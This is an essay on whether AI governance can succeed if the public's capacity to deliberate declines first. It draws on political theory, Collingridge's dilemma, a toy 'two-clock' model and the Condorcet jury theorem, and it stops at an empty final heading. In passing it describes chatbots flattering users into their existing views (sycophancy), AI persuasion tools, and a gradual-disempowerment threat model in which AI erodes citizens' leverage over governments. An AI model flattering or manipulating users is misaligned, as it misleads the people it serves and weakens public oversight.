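# Whether AI governance can succeed if the public's capacity to deliberate declines first

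## The question and the terms it depends on

AI governance consists of the laws, agency decisions, court rulings, international agreements and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. In a democracy, these rules normally draw part of their authority from citizens, who learn about a problem, argue over it, and convey their judgment to the officials who write the rules. Since chatbots came into general use in late 2022, political scientists and AI researchers have worried that AI could damage this process while the rules for it are still unfinished. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe a circular danger in which society loses the ability to coordinate against the risks of more advanced AI if AI tools erode public consensus and regulatory enforcement. UN Secretary-General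 António Guterres made a similar case to the Security Council on 24 November 2026. He said that AI is reshaping societies faster than institutions can adapt, and that AI-driven falsehoods have already undermined trust in political processes, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### Decline, timing and failure

The worry combines three claims. The decline claim is that AI lowers the public's capacity to deliberate. The timing claim is that this happens before regulation is settled. The failure claim is that AI governance fails as a result.

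Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. If AI degrades public debate only after a country has binding rules and a regulator to enforce them, the country's politics would suffer, but the AI rules might hold for a good while. If debate degrades early but an expert agency still writes decent rules, as agencies have long done for aircraft parts and drug trials, the decline and timing claims are true and the failure claim is false. Governance can also fail while the public deliberates well, because corporate lobbying defeats a bill or because models improve faster than a legislature can draft laws. So a failure of AI governance is, by itself, weak evidence that a decline in public debate caused it.

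Even the direction of AI's effect is in dispute. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible effects into epistemic (on citizens' ability to make informed choices), material (on the machinery of elections and government) and foundational (on principles such as accountability and equality). They found a matching opportunity for every class of risk. For instance, language models can spread misinformation but can also automate fact-checking.

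The timing claim depends on what "settled" means. Regulation is settled if its rules are binding, have an enforcer and a stable legal basis, and would survive a single change of government or company policy. A company's safety pledge is not settled, because the company can withdraw it, and neither is an executive order, because the next president can revoke it. A statute with a funded regulator comes much closer, but legislatures amend statutes too, so regulation can be more or less settled.

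### What a public needs in order to deliberate

The idea of deliberative capacity comes from political theory. John Dryzek, a theorist at the University of Canberra, set out a recent version in *Defending Democracy Through Deliberative Capacity Building*, a 2025 essay for the American Philosophical Association (APA) blog. Deliberation, in the minimal sense, is communication in which people weigh and reflect on their preferences, values and interests in a matter of common concern. Deliberative capacity is the degree to which a political system has places for deliberation that is "authentic, inclusive, and consequential". Dryzek treats it as a property of the whole system, including parliaments, media, social movements and online networks, so weakness in one part does not prove that the system as a whole is weak.

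Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use a closely related idea, a society's capacity to form shared judgments about common problems and to act on them through accountable institutions. This capacity has a social part, in which citizens form, contest and revise beliefs without systematic distortion, and a political part, in which institutions register those beliefs, turn them into decisions and answer for the results.

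Both accounts fit a working definition of deliberation capacity as a public's ability to get accurate information, hear opposing reasons, revise its views and convey its judgment to institutions that must respond.

Information is the most familiar part of the public's capacity to deliberate. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a chapter by Stockinger on how false content, deepfakes, social bots and personalised feeds can weaken the shared information that democratic discussion depends on. The chapter also lists fact-checking and tools for tracing content to its source among AI's benefits.

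People can lose exposure to opposing reasons in two ways. A chatbot that flatters its users may harden what each already believes and so push citizens apart. Summerfield and colleagues trace this flattery, known as sycophancy, to training in which human raters reward replies that echo their own views. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the opposite danger, that citizens' views converge as millions of people rely on similarly tuned models and the range of ideas in public narrows.

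Willingness to revise takes time and some effort. Dryzek's APA essay says current media suffer from "expressive overload" because speaking has never been easier, while spaces for reflection are scarce. A country can therefore have an enormous amount of political talk and little deliberation. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should reduce the friction of finding information but not the friction of deliberation itself. A public that got excellent summaries from chatbots and then let them weigh the arguments would be better informed, but it might be no better at judging.

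The channel to institutions is the part of this capacity that people most easily forget. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the example of a public-comment process, in which an agency invites citizens to write in about a draft rule. Officials tend to read a large number of fluent, well-argued letters as a sign that people know and care about the matter. If everyone uses an AI ghostwriter, fluency and volume no longer indicate effort or knowledge, even with strict identity checks and no fraud. The agency can then misread what the public wants, although each letter is honest and admissible. Capacity would fall in this case even if nobody believed anything false.

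On this definition, a change of opinion is not in itself a loss of capacity, since much of the purpose of deliberation is to let people change their minds. Summerfield and colleagues report an experiment in which three rounds of conversation with a language model reduced participants' belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20%, with effects that could last two months. Most people would call that an improvement. Using a similar method to promote a false claim would do damage, but the measured change in opinion could be the same. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to know whether the information was accurate, whether participants heard the other side, and whether they could still change their minds afterward. Unchanging opinions don't prove that the capacity is intact either, because a flattering chatbot would also produce them.

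A decline also has to be measured against a baseline, and this one was never very high. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that participatory channels have long favoured organised and wealthy groups, and argue that AI can intensify these existing inequalities. Dryzek blames the present state of public communication on politicians, a media mogul and the owners of social platforms, among others, so some of any decline would have happened without chatbots.

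### What counts as consent

Broad informed consent means that most of the people bound by a policy accept it with a fair understanding of what it does and what the alternatives are. This is a demanding standard, and three weaker things are often mistaken for it.

Support in a poll is the most common substitute for deliberation. Someone who tells a pollster that the government should regulate AI more strictly may have no idea what any bill contains or what it would cost. A vote carries more authority because it puts people into office, but it bundles dozens of issues into one choice. Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, observe that AI was rarely the headline issue in the US midterm campaign of November 2026, even though the result may prove a turning point for the industry. An election can therefore change AI policy without voters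 having judged that policy.

Acquiescence is obeying rules, or accepting a chatbot's terms of use, out of habit or because refusing is too much trouble. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes this from real authority. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), he writes that a legitimating argument has to establish a moral duty to obey a collective decision even when it goes against a person's own preferences. A later essay by Scharpf treats legitimacy as relational, tied to whether people can be persuaded to refrain from noncompliance, civil disobedience or violent protest. When people don't resist a rule, such persuasion may have worked, or nobody may have noticed the rule.

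The case for consent is strong. Scharpf cites the Roman-law maxim that a person who has consented to something cannot claim damages for it. But he also notes that where preferences conflict, the search for consensus may block every effective solution. Hardly any technical law has ever had broad informed consent. Few people, for example, could explain the capital rules that bind their own bank. If the absence of such consent were enough to show that governance had failed, most modern governance would have failed long before AI.

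### Kinds of legitimacy

Central banking is a familiar case that helps show what a rule can rest on instead. When a central bank raises interest rates, mortgage payments go up and some firms lay off staff, even though no voter chose the new rate.

Input legitimacy is the claim to rule that comes from the participation and authorisation of the governed. The bank has some of it indirectly, because an elected parliament wrote its mandate and elected politicians typically choose its governors. Output legitimacy is the claim to rule that comes from solving people's problems well, which for the bank means mainly keeping prices stable. It also includes safeguards, such as individual rights and independent courts, that stop those in power from serving themselves. Scharpf took the pair from the phrases "by the people" and "for the people" in Lincoln's Gettysburg Address.

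Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, added the category of throughput legitimacy for what happens between input and output. It is the claim to rule that comes from open, fair and accountable procedure. Her paper *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* calls it governance "with the people". A central bank earns it by publishing the reasons for its decisions, answering questions in parliament, and listening to trade unions as well as lenders.

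These sources of authority do not substitute for one another freely. Schmidt and Wood (2019) explain in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* that scholars often assume input and output can trade off, so that good results make up for thin participation, or popular approval for poor results. Good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either, though bad procedure can discredit both. If the public can no longer deliberate, an AI regulator has less input legitimacy to draw on, and open hearings will not replace it, so the regulator must rely on results. A central bank can point to inflation figures every month, but a regulator whose rule prevents an AI disaster has no visible result to show.

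If the public becomes less able to deliberate, results could also suffer. Scharpf sees deliberative democracy as linking input and output, since public argument is supposed both to express what people want and to weed out bad policy.

Perceived legitimacy is the factual question of whether people accept an institution's right to decide, not whether they ought to. A central bank with a sound mandate and careful procedures can still lose the public's trust after a year of steep price rises. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy without settling whether an institution is legitimate in the other senses.

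The central bank case also shows that legitimacy depends on who counts as "the people". In Scharpf's example, the German Bundesbank had full authority at home to set interest rates, but its decisions could cause unemployment in France, where nobody had given it that authority. Decisions made in San Francisco or Washington about AI models affect users abroad in much the same way.

### What success would look like

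Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, object that discussions of AI governance often judge it only by its outcomes and overlook procedure. A fair test has to cover both, so AI governance succeeds when it produces rules that reduce harm and that people have reason to accept. A secret deal between officials and a company might keep a dangerous model off the market but still fail, because the people it affects could not examine it or object to it. A popular law that changes nothing also fails, because it does not reduce harm.

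"Have reason to accept" is a deliberately weaker standard than consent. People can have good reason to accept a food-safety rule they have never heard of. If success required broad informed consent, the claim that AI governance fails once the public's capacity to deliberate has declined would be true by definition.

Four governance pathways, meaning types of institution through which AI can be governed, might pass this test:

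- Government agencies write and enforce detailed rules under powers that a legislature has given them.
- Courts decide disputes over harm or rights after someone brings a case, and their rulings shape what other developers dare to do.
- International bodies let states agree on common standards, for which they usually depend on those same states for enforcement.
- AI companies set rules for their own models through safety policies, audits and terms of use.

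Each pathway loses some legitimacy when it is used without broad informed consent. The loss may be in authorisation, accountability, reversibility, public acceptance or contestability, which is the power of affected people to take a challenge to someone who can change the decision. These losses differ between pathways. For example, Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that companies may strengthen accountability and transparency but currently lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic.

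### How far regulation is settled in December 2026

The timing claim is still relevant because most of the world has not settled how to regulate AI. The European Union has come furthest. Its AI Act is binding, and the duties for general-purpose models kept their timetable, but amendments adopted in July moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's guide, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the United States, states keep passing binding AI laws despite a warning from President Trump, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports. However, a bipartisan draft bill would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Six large companies have promised the White House to hire outside safety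 auditors by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The Council of Europe (2026) has a legally binding convention on AI and human rights, with 21 signatories as of June. No global treaty with an enforcer exists, and in late November Guterres was still asking governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

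## Why the order of events might matter

Governments often wait to regulate a new technology, and often for decent reasons, because the harms are unclear, the products keep changing, and a bad law can last for decades. According to the sequencing argument, waiting is more dangerous with AI because the technology may meanwhile weaken the public and the institutions that would have to write the rules, making regulation harder later.

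### Collingridge's dilemma

The usual starting point is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs his argument. To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily but cannot tell what needs changing. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become "costly and slow".

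Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today those effects are easy to see, but changing cars is hard because so much else depends on them. A city that wants fewer cars may also have to rethink its buses, its suburbs and where people shop.

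*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes the stronger claim that late intervention may not work at all in systems where one failure sets off others, even if it is based on much better information. An example of such a system is a market where many firms run the same trading software.

In both accounts, the people in control stay roughly the same while the technology changes. Cars polluted the air, for example, but did not make voters worse at thinking about cars. The sequencing argument adds the possibility that AI might also change the people who are supposed to control it.

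### How AI could weaken the people who regulate it

Two years before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) made an early version of the argument in *Persuasion Tools*, a blog post he labelled as speculation. He imagined AI that would help people argue for any conclusion to any audience, with tools ranging from news feeds to "coaches" that tell a user what to say to win over a particular person. He expected a deterioration in collective reasoning, "but not a massive one", because he thought the tools would improve slowly and defences would improve too.

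He worried about even a small deterioration because a society that is worse at noticing and solving problems in general will also be worse at noticing and solving problems with AI. In his view, the key date is when it becomes too late to reduce the risk, which may be well before any disaster. A decline in public reasoning brings that date forward. His evidence that reasoning had already declined was mostly his impression of the previous decade, and he gave only a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

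William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, use the term "epistemic disruption" for AI's effects on how people reason, individually and collectively. Their 2025 paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, lists several ways this could go badly. AI could argue skilfully for falsehoods or help harmful ideologies spread. People could also react by refusing to be persuaded of anything, even things that are true, which would make them hard to fool but unable to revise their views.

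Faster technological progress would make this worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, while people would think and parliaments would act about as slowly as they do now. They compare this to living through the last century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Decisions would suffer even if nobody were deceived, because there would be less time to think about each one. They also warn that AI able to disrupt collective reasoning may arrive before AI able to help govern the disruption, and that some opportunities close early because treaties and institutions take years to build. Much of this depends on the speed-up, since slower progress would give societies more time to learn by trial and error.

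*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how officials could come to have little reason to listen to the public, even if the public still deliberates well. Citizens influence a government by voting, but also because it needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. If AI does most of that work and AI profits supply most of the revenue, the government needs its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on oil money and tend to answer less to their people.

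Kulveit and colleagues argue that when other parts of society push back against a loss of human influence, they can just move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost work to AI, for example, people come to rely on a state that no longer needs them. The paper also argues that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and government could reinforce one another until they are "effectively irreversible".

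That argument rests on incentives, which do not always determine the outcome. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. But it was already a stable democracy when the money arrived, so the case also gives some support to the idea that the order of events matters.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fit many of these dangers into one model, in which governance is a loop. Citizens send votes, complaints and lawsuits to institutions (input), institutions turn these into decisions (processing), and citizens learn about the decisions and respond (feedback). The loop fails if one stage stops affecting the next. The working draft describes seven ways in which AI could cause this, and for each it considers whether better alignment would help:

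| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Would better alignment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people rely on similar models, so the range of public arguments narrows | Partly, but current alignment methods are one of the causes |
| Belief reinforcement | Personalised assistants harden what each user already believes | Partly, if training rewards honesty over pleasing the user |
| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap AI text overwhelms the officials who must read it | No |
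| Epistemic flood | Plausible content becomes much cheaper to make than to check | Only at the margin |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an AI-assisted decision came about | Partly, but scale and trade secrets remain obstacles |
| Normative centralization | Governments that buy a model also import its developer's values | No, since this happens when alignment works as intended |
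| Power concentration | AI replaces the work and participation that gave citizens leverage | No |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven mechanisms are already visible to some degree, but examples of a mechanism at work do not show how much capacity a country has lost overall. The more important claim for the order of events is that AI safety itself needs working institutions, because somebody has to decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it. If AI damages those institutions first, better engineering will not make up for the loss.

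### A model with two clocks

A toy model can show what must be true for the sequencing argument to hold. All its numbers are invented, and it makes the big simplification of treating deliberation capacity as a single quantity.

One clock measures decline. Set today's capacity at 1 and suppose it falls by a share *d* each year, so that after *t* years it is (1 − *d*)^*t*. Suppose also that a country can settle its AI regulation only while capacity is at least 0.7. The deadline, in years, is then:

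ln(0.7) / ln(1 − *d*)

If capacity falls by 5% a year, the deadline is about 7 years away. At 10% a year it is about 3.4 years away. The threshold matters as much as the rate of decline:

| Annual fall in capacity | Deadline if threshold is 0.9 | Deadline if threshold is 0.7 | Deadline if threshold is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.2 years | 17.7 years | 34.3 years |
| 5% | 2.1 years | 7.0 years | 13.5 years |
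| 10% | 1.0 year | 3.4 years | 6.6 years |

The order of events also depends on how long regulation takes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law's duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest, more than six and a half years later. At that speed, a country that started today would narrowly meet a seven-year deadline but miss a 3.4-year deadline by more than three years.

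Collingridge's dilemma further shortens the time a country has to govern AI well, because the country must first learn what to regulate. If that takes four years and the public's capacity to deliberate falls by 10% a year, that capacity will be too low for good governance before the country knows what to regulate.

Without a threshold, however, there is no deadline. Suppose that a country has a 10% chance of settling its rules this year and that the chance falls in proportion to capacity. If capacity declines by 5% a year, the chance is about 7.0% after seven years and 6.6% after eight. Delay still reduces the chance, but there is no sudden drop after year seven, and a country that waits longer can still settle its rules.

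The deadline can also disappear if capacity recovers. Suppose capacity falls by 5% a year, but people also regain 15% of the lost capacity each year as they learn to spot fakes and institutions change their procedures. Capacity then levels off at 0.75 and never reaches the threshold of 0.7. If the annual fall is 10% and the rate of recovery stays the same, capacity falls toward 0.6 and crosses the threshold after about 4.8 years, so recovery delays the crossing by less than a year and a half.

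So a lot depends on how well societies adapt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues grant that history offers some support for the view that societies will adapt on their own, as they did to the printing press and the internet. But they argue that institutions may now have years to adapt rather than decades, and that AI may erode the capacity they need to do so. In the model, the recovery rate would then fall along with capacity. Nobody has measured either rate, so the model cannot predict when the deadline is, or whether there is one.

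### Many voters, few independent opinions

A voting theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives one possible reason for a threshold. It concerns a group that decides between two options by majority vote. According to *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones if the voters judge independently and each is competent, meaning more likely to be right than wrong.

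If 101 voters each have a 55% chance of picking the right option, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each voter's chance falls seven percentage points to 48%, the majority's chance of being right falls roughly fifty points to about 34%, because a large group magnifies a slight tendency to be wrong as well as a slight tendency to be right.

This is a real threshold, at one half, but it applies only to questions that have a right answer, as "Will this testing rule catch dangerous models?" might. The question "How much risk is worth taking for cheaper medicine?" has no right answer, or at least none that a vote could be checked against.

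The theorem also relies on independence, and real voters read the same newspapers and talk to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, write that voter independence is "notoriously violated". A formula that survey statisticians use gives a rough idea of the damage. If *n* voters' judgments have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as this many independent voters:

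*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between voters' errors is 0.1, 101 voters are equivalent to about 9 independent ones. Nine independent voters who are each right 55% of the time reach the right majority about 62% of the time, compared with 84% for 101 independent voters. Adding more people hardly helps, because at this correlation even a million voters are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. The formula behind these equivalents is a heuristic, and the exact accuracy depends on how people's errors depend on one another. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors can reverse the advantage of a majority vote.

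AI could create this kind of correlation if millions of people put their political questions to a few similar models. In an extreme case, all 101 voters ask the same chatbot and copy its answer. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, each voter's accuracy rises from 55% to 80%. But the majority's accuracy falls slightly, from 84% to 80%, because the voters all make the same mistakes and can no longer outvote each other's errors. A study that tested these voters one at a time would find a large benefit from AI and miss the decline in the majority's accuracy.

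Errors would also be harder to catch. When a newspaper prints something false, its rivals can attack it in public. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that conversations with AI are private, so people have no common place to notice that a model has given everybody the same slanted account. Asking several chatbots may not help much if the models make similar mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites a paper on panels of AI graders titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

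Shared reliance is not always bad, though. If the chatbot in the example were right 95% of the time, the majority would do better by copying it than by voting independently. In *Jury Theorems* (2019), a later survey of these theorems, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence and competence are in tension. A good newspaper, for example, makes its readers better informed, but its errors can mislead them all at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the idea that huge groups are infallible but defend the more modest idea that larger groups are more reliable. Whether AI makes group judgment more reliable therefore depends on whether the accuracy it adds outweighs the independence it removes, which could vary by topic.

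### Did the public ever have the capacity?

A sceptic could reply that the public has little capacity to deliberate that it could lose. Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people respond to the mostly second-hand pictures of the world in their heads. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he dismissed the ideal of a citizen competent to judge every public question. He thought the public could do little more than support or oppose the people in charge, mainly when something had gone wrong, and that the details were a job for insiders and experts.

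The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but rejected the conclusion. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he argued that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. In his view, experts who lose touch with ordinary people will stop knowing which problems need fixing. He saw the public's weakness as a reason to improve the conditions of debate.

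If Lippmann was right, the threshold of 0.7 in the two-clock model is probably too high. Most technical rules never had broad informed consent, so governments might be able to regulate AI even with a public less able to deliberate than today's.

A decline could still matter. Even Lippmann's public has to be able to tell when the people in charge have failed and remove them, which takes some accurate information and at least two sides willing to argue. If the public's competence is already low, a smaller decline can also do harm. In Condorcet's example, when each voter has a 55% chance of being right, the majority usually gets the answer right, but a fairly small drop, to below 50%, would make it usually wrong.

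If, as Dewey argued, the public's capacity to deliberate depends on the conditions of debate, AI can damage or improve that capacity by changing those conditions.

### Could AI raise it instead?

MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think AI will probably improve reasoning overall. They hope it will quickly add context to misleading posts, as the volunteers behind X's "community notes" do now, and make forecasts that people can check against what happens. They also point out that an AI can talk through a complicated issue for as long as the user likes, while people arguing on social media quickly lose patience.

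In the blog post *AI and democracy*, Lionel Page (2026) argues that cheap expertise could shift power from politicians to citizens. A voter could ask an AI whether a minister's claim fits the evidence and whether the minister said the opposite last year. As an example of what automation can do, Page cites a Brazilian project, begun in 2016, whose software looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes what it finds. Page also cites an experiment in which people who researched political questions with AI learned about as much as those who used ordinary web searches. That result is encouraging, but it isn't an improvement on what people already had.

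The argument that the order of events matters depends on the public's capacity to deliberate declining while governments are writing their rules for AI. If that capacity is rising instead, there is no deadline, and waiting has an advantage because a better-informed public would write the rules.

Page's good scenario requires that people have AI agents that serve their own interests, and that market forces, transparency and competition limit how far AI companies can slant the content. Meeting some of these conditions may require regulation, so the benefits could depend on rules that do not exist yet.

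Page also describes a scenario in which a government uses AI agents to watch every citizen. The East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and 190,000 informants to watch some 16 million people. AI could watch everyone at a fraction of the cost. People in such a country might have excellent information and still be too frightened to discuss it. This is mainly a danger in authoritarian states.

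Good AI answers could also hide a loss of judgment. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) deliberately assumes an AI that carries out every task perfectly. Even then, a student might hand in a fluent essay without being able to explain its main claim, and a public agency might send an applicant a correct decision that nobody they can reach is able to justify. Yao calls this "capacity dissolution". The loss builds up because each task people successfully hand over leaves them one less chance to practise judging such work, and nobody notices until someone has to challenge a result. The argument is conceptual, with no measurements behind it, and Yao accepts that many skills can fade harmlessly.

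It is possible to be optimistic about the long run and still worry about the next few years, which is roughly MacAskill and Moorhouse's position. If persuasion tools spread before good fact-checking does, the public's capacity to deliberate could fall and then rise above where it started. How much the temporary decline matters depends on whether people can later reverse the decisions they make during it. They can repair a bad tax law later, but a treaty could bind them for sixty years, and a concentration of power could be impossible to undo.

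### Are early rules better rules?

Even if the public's capacity to deliberate is declining, that does not necessarily mean governments should hurry to regulate AI, because early rules written in ignorance may be worse than late ones. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, notes that some early attempts to regulate cyberspace overreached. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025), which is mainly about quantum technology, criticises the EU's AI Act for using categories that presume regulators can define risks in advance. The EU has postponed some of the Act's duties, which shows that even a binding early law may need changes before it takes full effect.

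Collingridge thought that predicting a new technology's effects was hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, or "corrigible". They should be able to discover a mistake quickly, and discovering and undoing it should cost little. For AI, this would favour a rule with a fixed review date over one that stays in force until a legislature has time to revisit it.

Croy argues that Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct would be useless in practice if prediction really were impossible. Doing so costs money, and early on nobody knows how much is worth spending. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew there would be anything to monitor.

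But Croy also thinks that Collingridge exaggerated our ignorance. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to foresee than those of the petrol car in 1908, because people had decades of experience with cars. AI in 2026 looks more like the electric car. Hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots for several years, and social media gave governments plenty of experience with technologies that shape public debate. Regulators can know a fair amount about sycophancy or fake audio today while still knowing very little about what AI will do to armies or labour markets in 2035.

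This makes it reasonable to act early on some things and wait on others. A law could settle now who regulates AI, what companies must disclose and who can challenge a decision, while leaving technical limits to rules that the regulator must review every two years. The provisions in the law would survive a change of government, and the technical limits, which are the most likely to be wrong, would be the easiest to change.

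However, Collingridge's advice assumes that people will still notice mistakes and be able to agree on what to do about them. If the public's capacity to deliberate declines, a company or government can also weaken a flexible rule more easily without anyone objecting. A two-year review is of little use if few people outside the AI companies can tell by then whether the rule has worked.

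## What can justify rules that most people have not understood

If the public becomes less able to deliberate, governments will still make rules about AI, and people who never followed the debate will have to obey them. Political philosophers have long asked what justifies such rules. Their answers start from different premises, so a decline in the public's ability to deliberate would weaken some of them much more than others.

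### Rules that people could agree to

Under the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's discourse principle (1998), a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a discussion. A rule that few people have read can still pass, because the test requires only that people could agree. But even a wise official can't apply the test alone by imagining what everyone would say. People's lives and interests differ too much, so they have to judge the rule from their own points of view, in actual conversation.

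Habermas (2022) argues in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* that because modern states cannot claim that God chose their rulers, the authority of their laws has to come from the procedure used to make them. On his account, a procedure gives laws authority if it includes everyone affected as equals and if its decisions depend on the reasons raised in earlier discussion. People who lose a vote can then presume that the result is at least reasonable, because the relevant information and the arguments on both sides have been heard.

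Habermas calls this presumption falsifiable, and a decline in public debate could falsify it. In his account, the most careful deliberation happens in parliaments. The wider public has a narrower job, which is to form competing opinions that guide people's votes, and journalists filter the information it receives. He feared that people who get their news only from social media were retreating into closed, half-public circles. If that goes far enough, the premise about inclusion still holds because everyone can vote, but the votes no longer depend on reasons that anyone has tested.

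Under the theory, citizens need to be able to assume that their votes count equally and that they have a fair chance to get dubious decisions revised. Institutions can sometimes fall short of this, as long as they don't contradict it openly and for years. A decade of bad debate would therefore not invalidate every law that a parliament passed during it.

### Better than a coin toss

The American philosopher David Estlund asks less of the public. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues roughly as follows:

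1. Some political decisions are better than others, and some people know better than others which ones these are.
2. Knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule, because other people may reasonably doubt that the supposed expert knows better.
3. A justification for ruling people must therefore be acceptable to every qualified point of view. (The view that one race has a right to rule the others, for instance, is not qualified.)
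4. Fairness alone cannot justify a procedure, since tossing a coin is perfectly fair.
5. So a procedure has authority if it tends to decide better than chance and is the most reliable one that all qualified points of view can accept.

Estlund thinks democracy is that procedure. He compares it to a jury trial, where a jailer must not free a prisoner just because he privately thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict binds him even if it is mistaken, because jury trials are fairly good at finding the truth. Estlund also argues that if it would be morally wrong to refuse consent to the system, it has authority just as if people had consented, so on his view a law can bind someone who has never heard of it.

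Estlund's argument depends on the premise that democracy decides better than chance, and that premise is at risk. He refuses to rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, partly because voters can easily do worse than chance. People with a systematically racist outlook, for example, may be wrong on almost every question that involves race. An AI model that gave millions of users the same slanted account of some other topic could produce the same kind of error. If voters do worse than chance, a coin toss is more accurate than an election and just as fair.

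It is hard to tell how close any country is to that point. Estlund warns against reading too much into surveys that show how little voters know, because parents also do badly on questionnaires about raising healthy children but may still make good decisions. He also denies that a standard is wrong just because people are unlikely to meet it, since people can easily do some things they almost certainly never will, such as dancing like a chicken in front of their boss. A serious decline would raise the harder case of citizens who are unable to judge, not merely unwilling to try. They would not be to blame, but that would not give their decisions authority, just as it would not for a jury that could not follow the evidence.

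Estlund allows that if one side distorts a debate and nobody can stop it, a second distortion in the opposite direction may bring the outcome closer to what a fair debate would have produced. Public funding for the poorer side in a dispute over an AI bill might be an example.

### The power to object

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and answers to nobody. A state also interferes with people when it taxes and punishes them, and it avoids being a master only if its citizens control it. Pettit thinks citizens can exercise much of this control by challenging decisions, without having to write or approve each one.

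People can challenge a decision effectively only if officials give reasons they can dispute, they have a channel for disputing them, and someone impartial hears the complaint. In a later book, *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit proposes a test for whether control is working. People who lose should be able to blame an unwelcome decision on bad luck, not on someone else's will ruling over them.

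This argument can hold even when most people know little about the rules, because one patients' group with a good lawyer can challenge a rule that ten million people have never read. It would therefore probably hold up better than Habermas's argument if public debate declined moderately.

But Pettit also requires that citizens share control equally, and that condition could fail unnoticed. If only large companies can still make sense of a 400-page rule, there may be as many hearings and lawsuits as before, but nearly all the pressure from them will favor the companies. AI-written complaints could also overwhelm the people who hear them, the congestion that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe. Most people would then still have a legal right to object but would gain little from it.

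### Rule by the competent

The philosopher Jason Brennan also starts from a jury but draws the opposite lesson. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that nobody should have to go to prison because jurors ignored the evidence or convicted out of spite. He thinks it is presumptively unjust to take away people's liberty or property, or to seriously damage their prospects, through an incompetent decision. Elections can do all of this to millions of people, and in his view many voters know very little or treat politics as a team sport. He concludes that epistocracy, a system that gives more power to the informed, would be more just than democracy if it worked better.

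An epistocracy could require voters to pass an exam, or it could give extra votes to people with more knowledge. In a milder version, everyone votes and takes a short test of political knowledge, and statisticians then estimate what the same public would have chosen if better informed.

A decline in public debate strengthens Brennan's argument, because it makes his premise that voters are incompetent more true. His weak premise is that a society can find a more competent system that the people left out have reason to accept. Someone has to write the voter exam, and a public that no longer agrees on basic facts is unlikely to agree on the answers. AI makes this harder because many of the people who know most about the leading models work for the companies that build them.

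Brennan agrees with Estlund that expertise gives nobody a right to rule. He claims only that incompetent people have no right to impose their decisions on others. That may be correct, but it doesn't identify who would decide well. Knowing how an AI model works also isn't enough to decide how much risk a town should accept in return for jobs.

### Results where there is no single public

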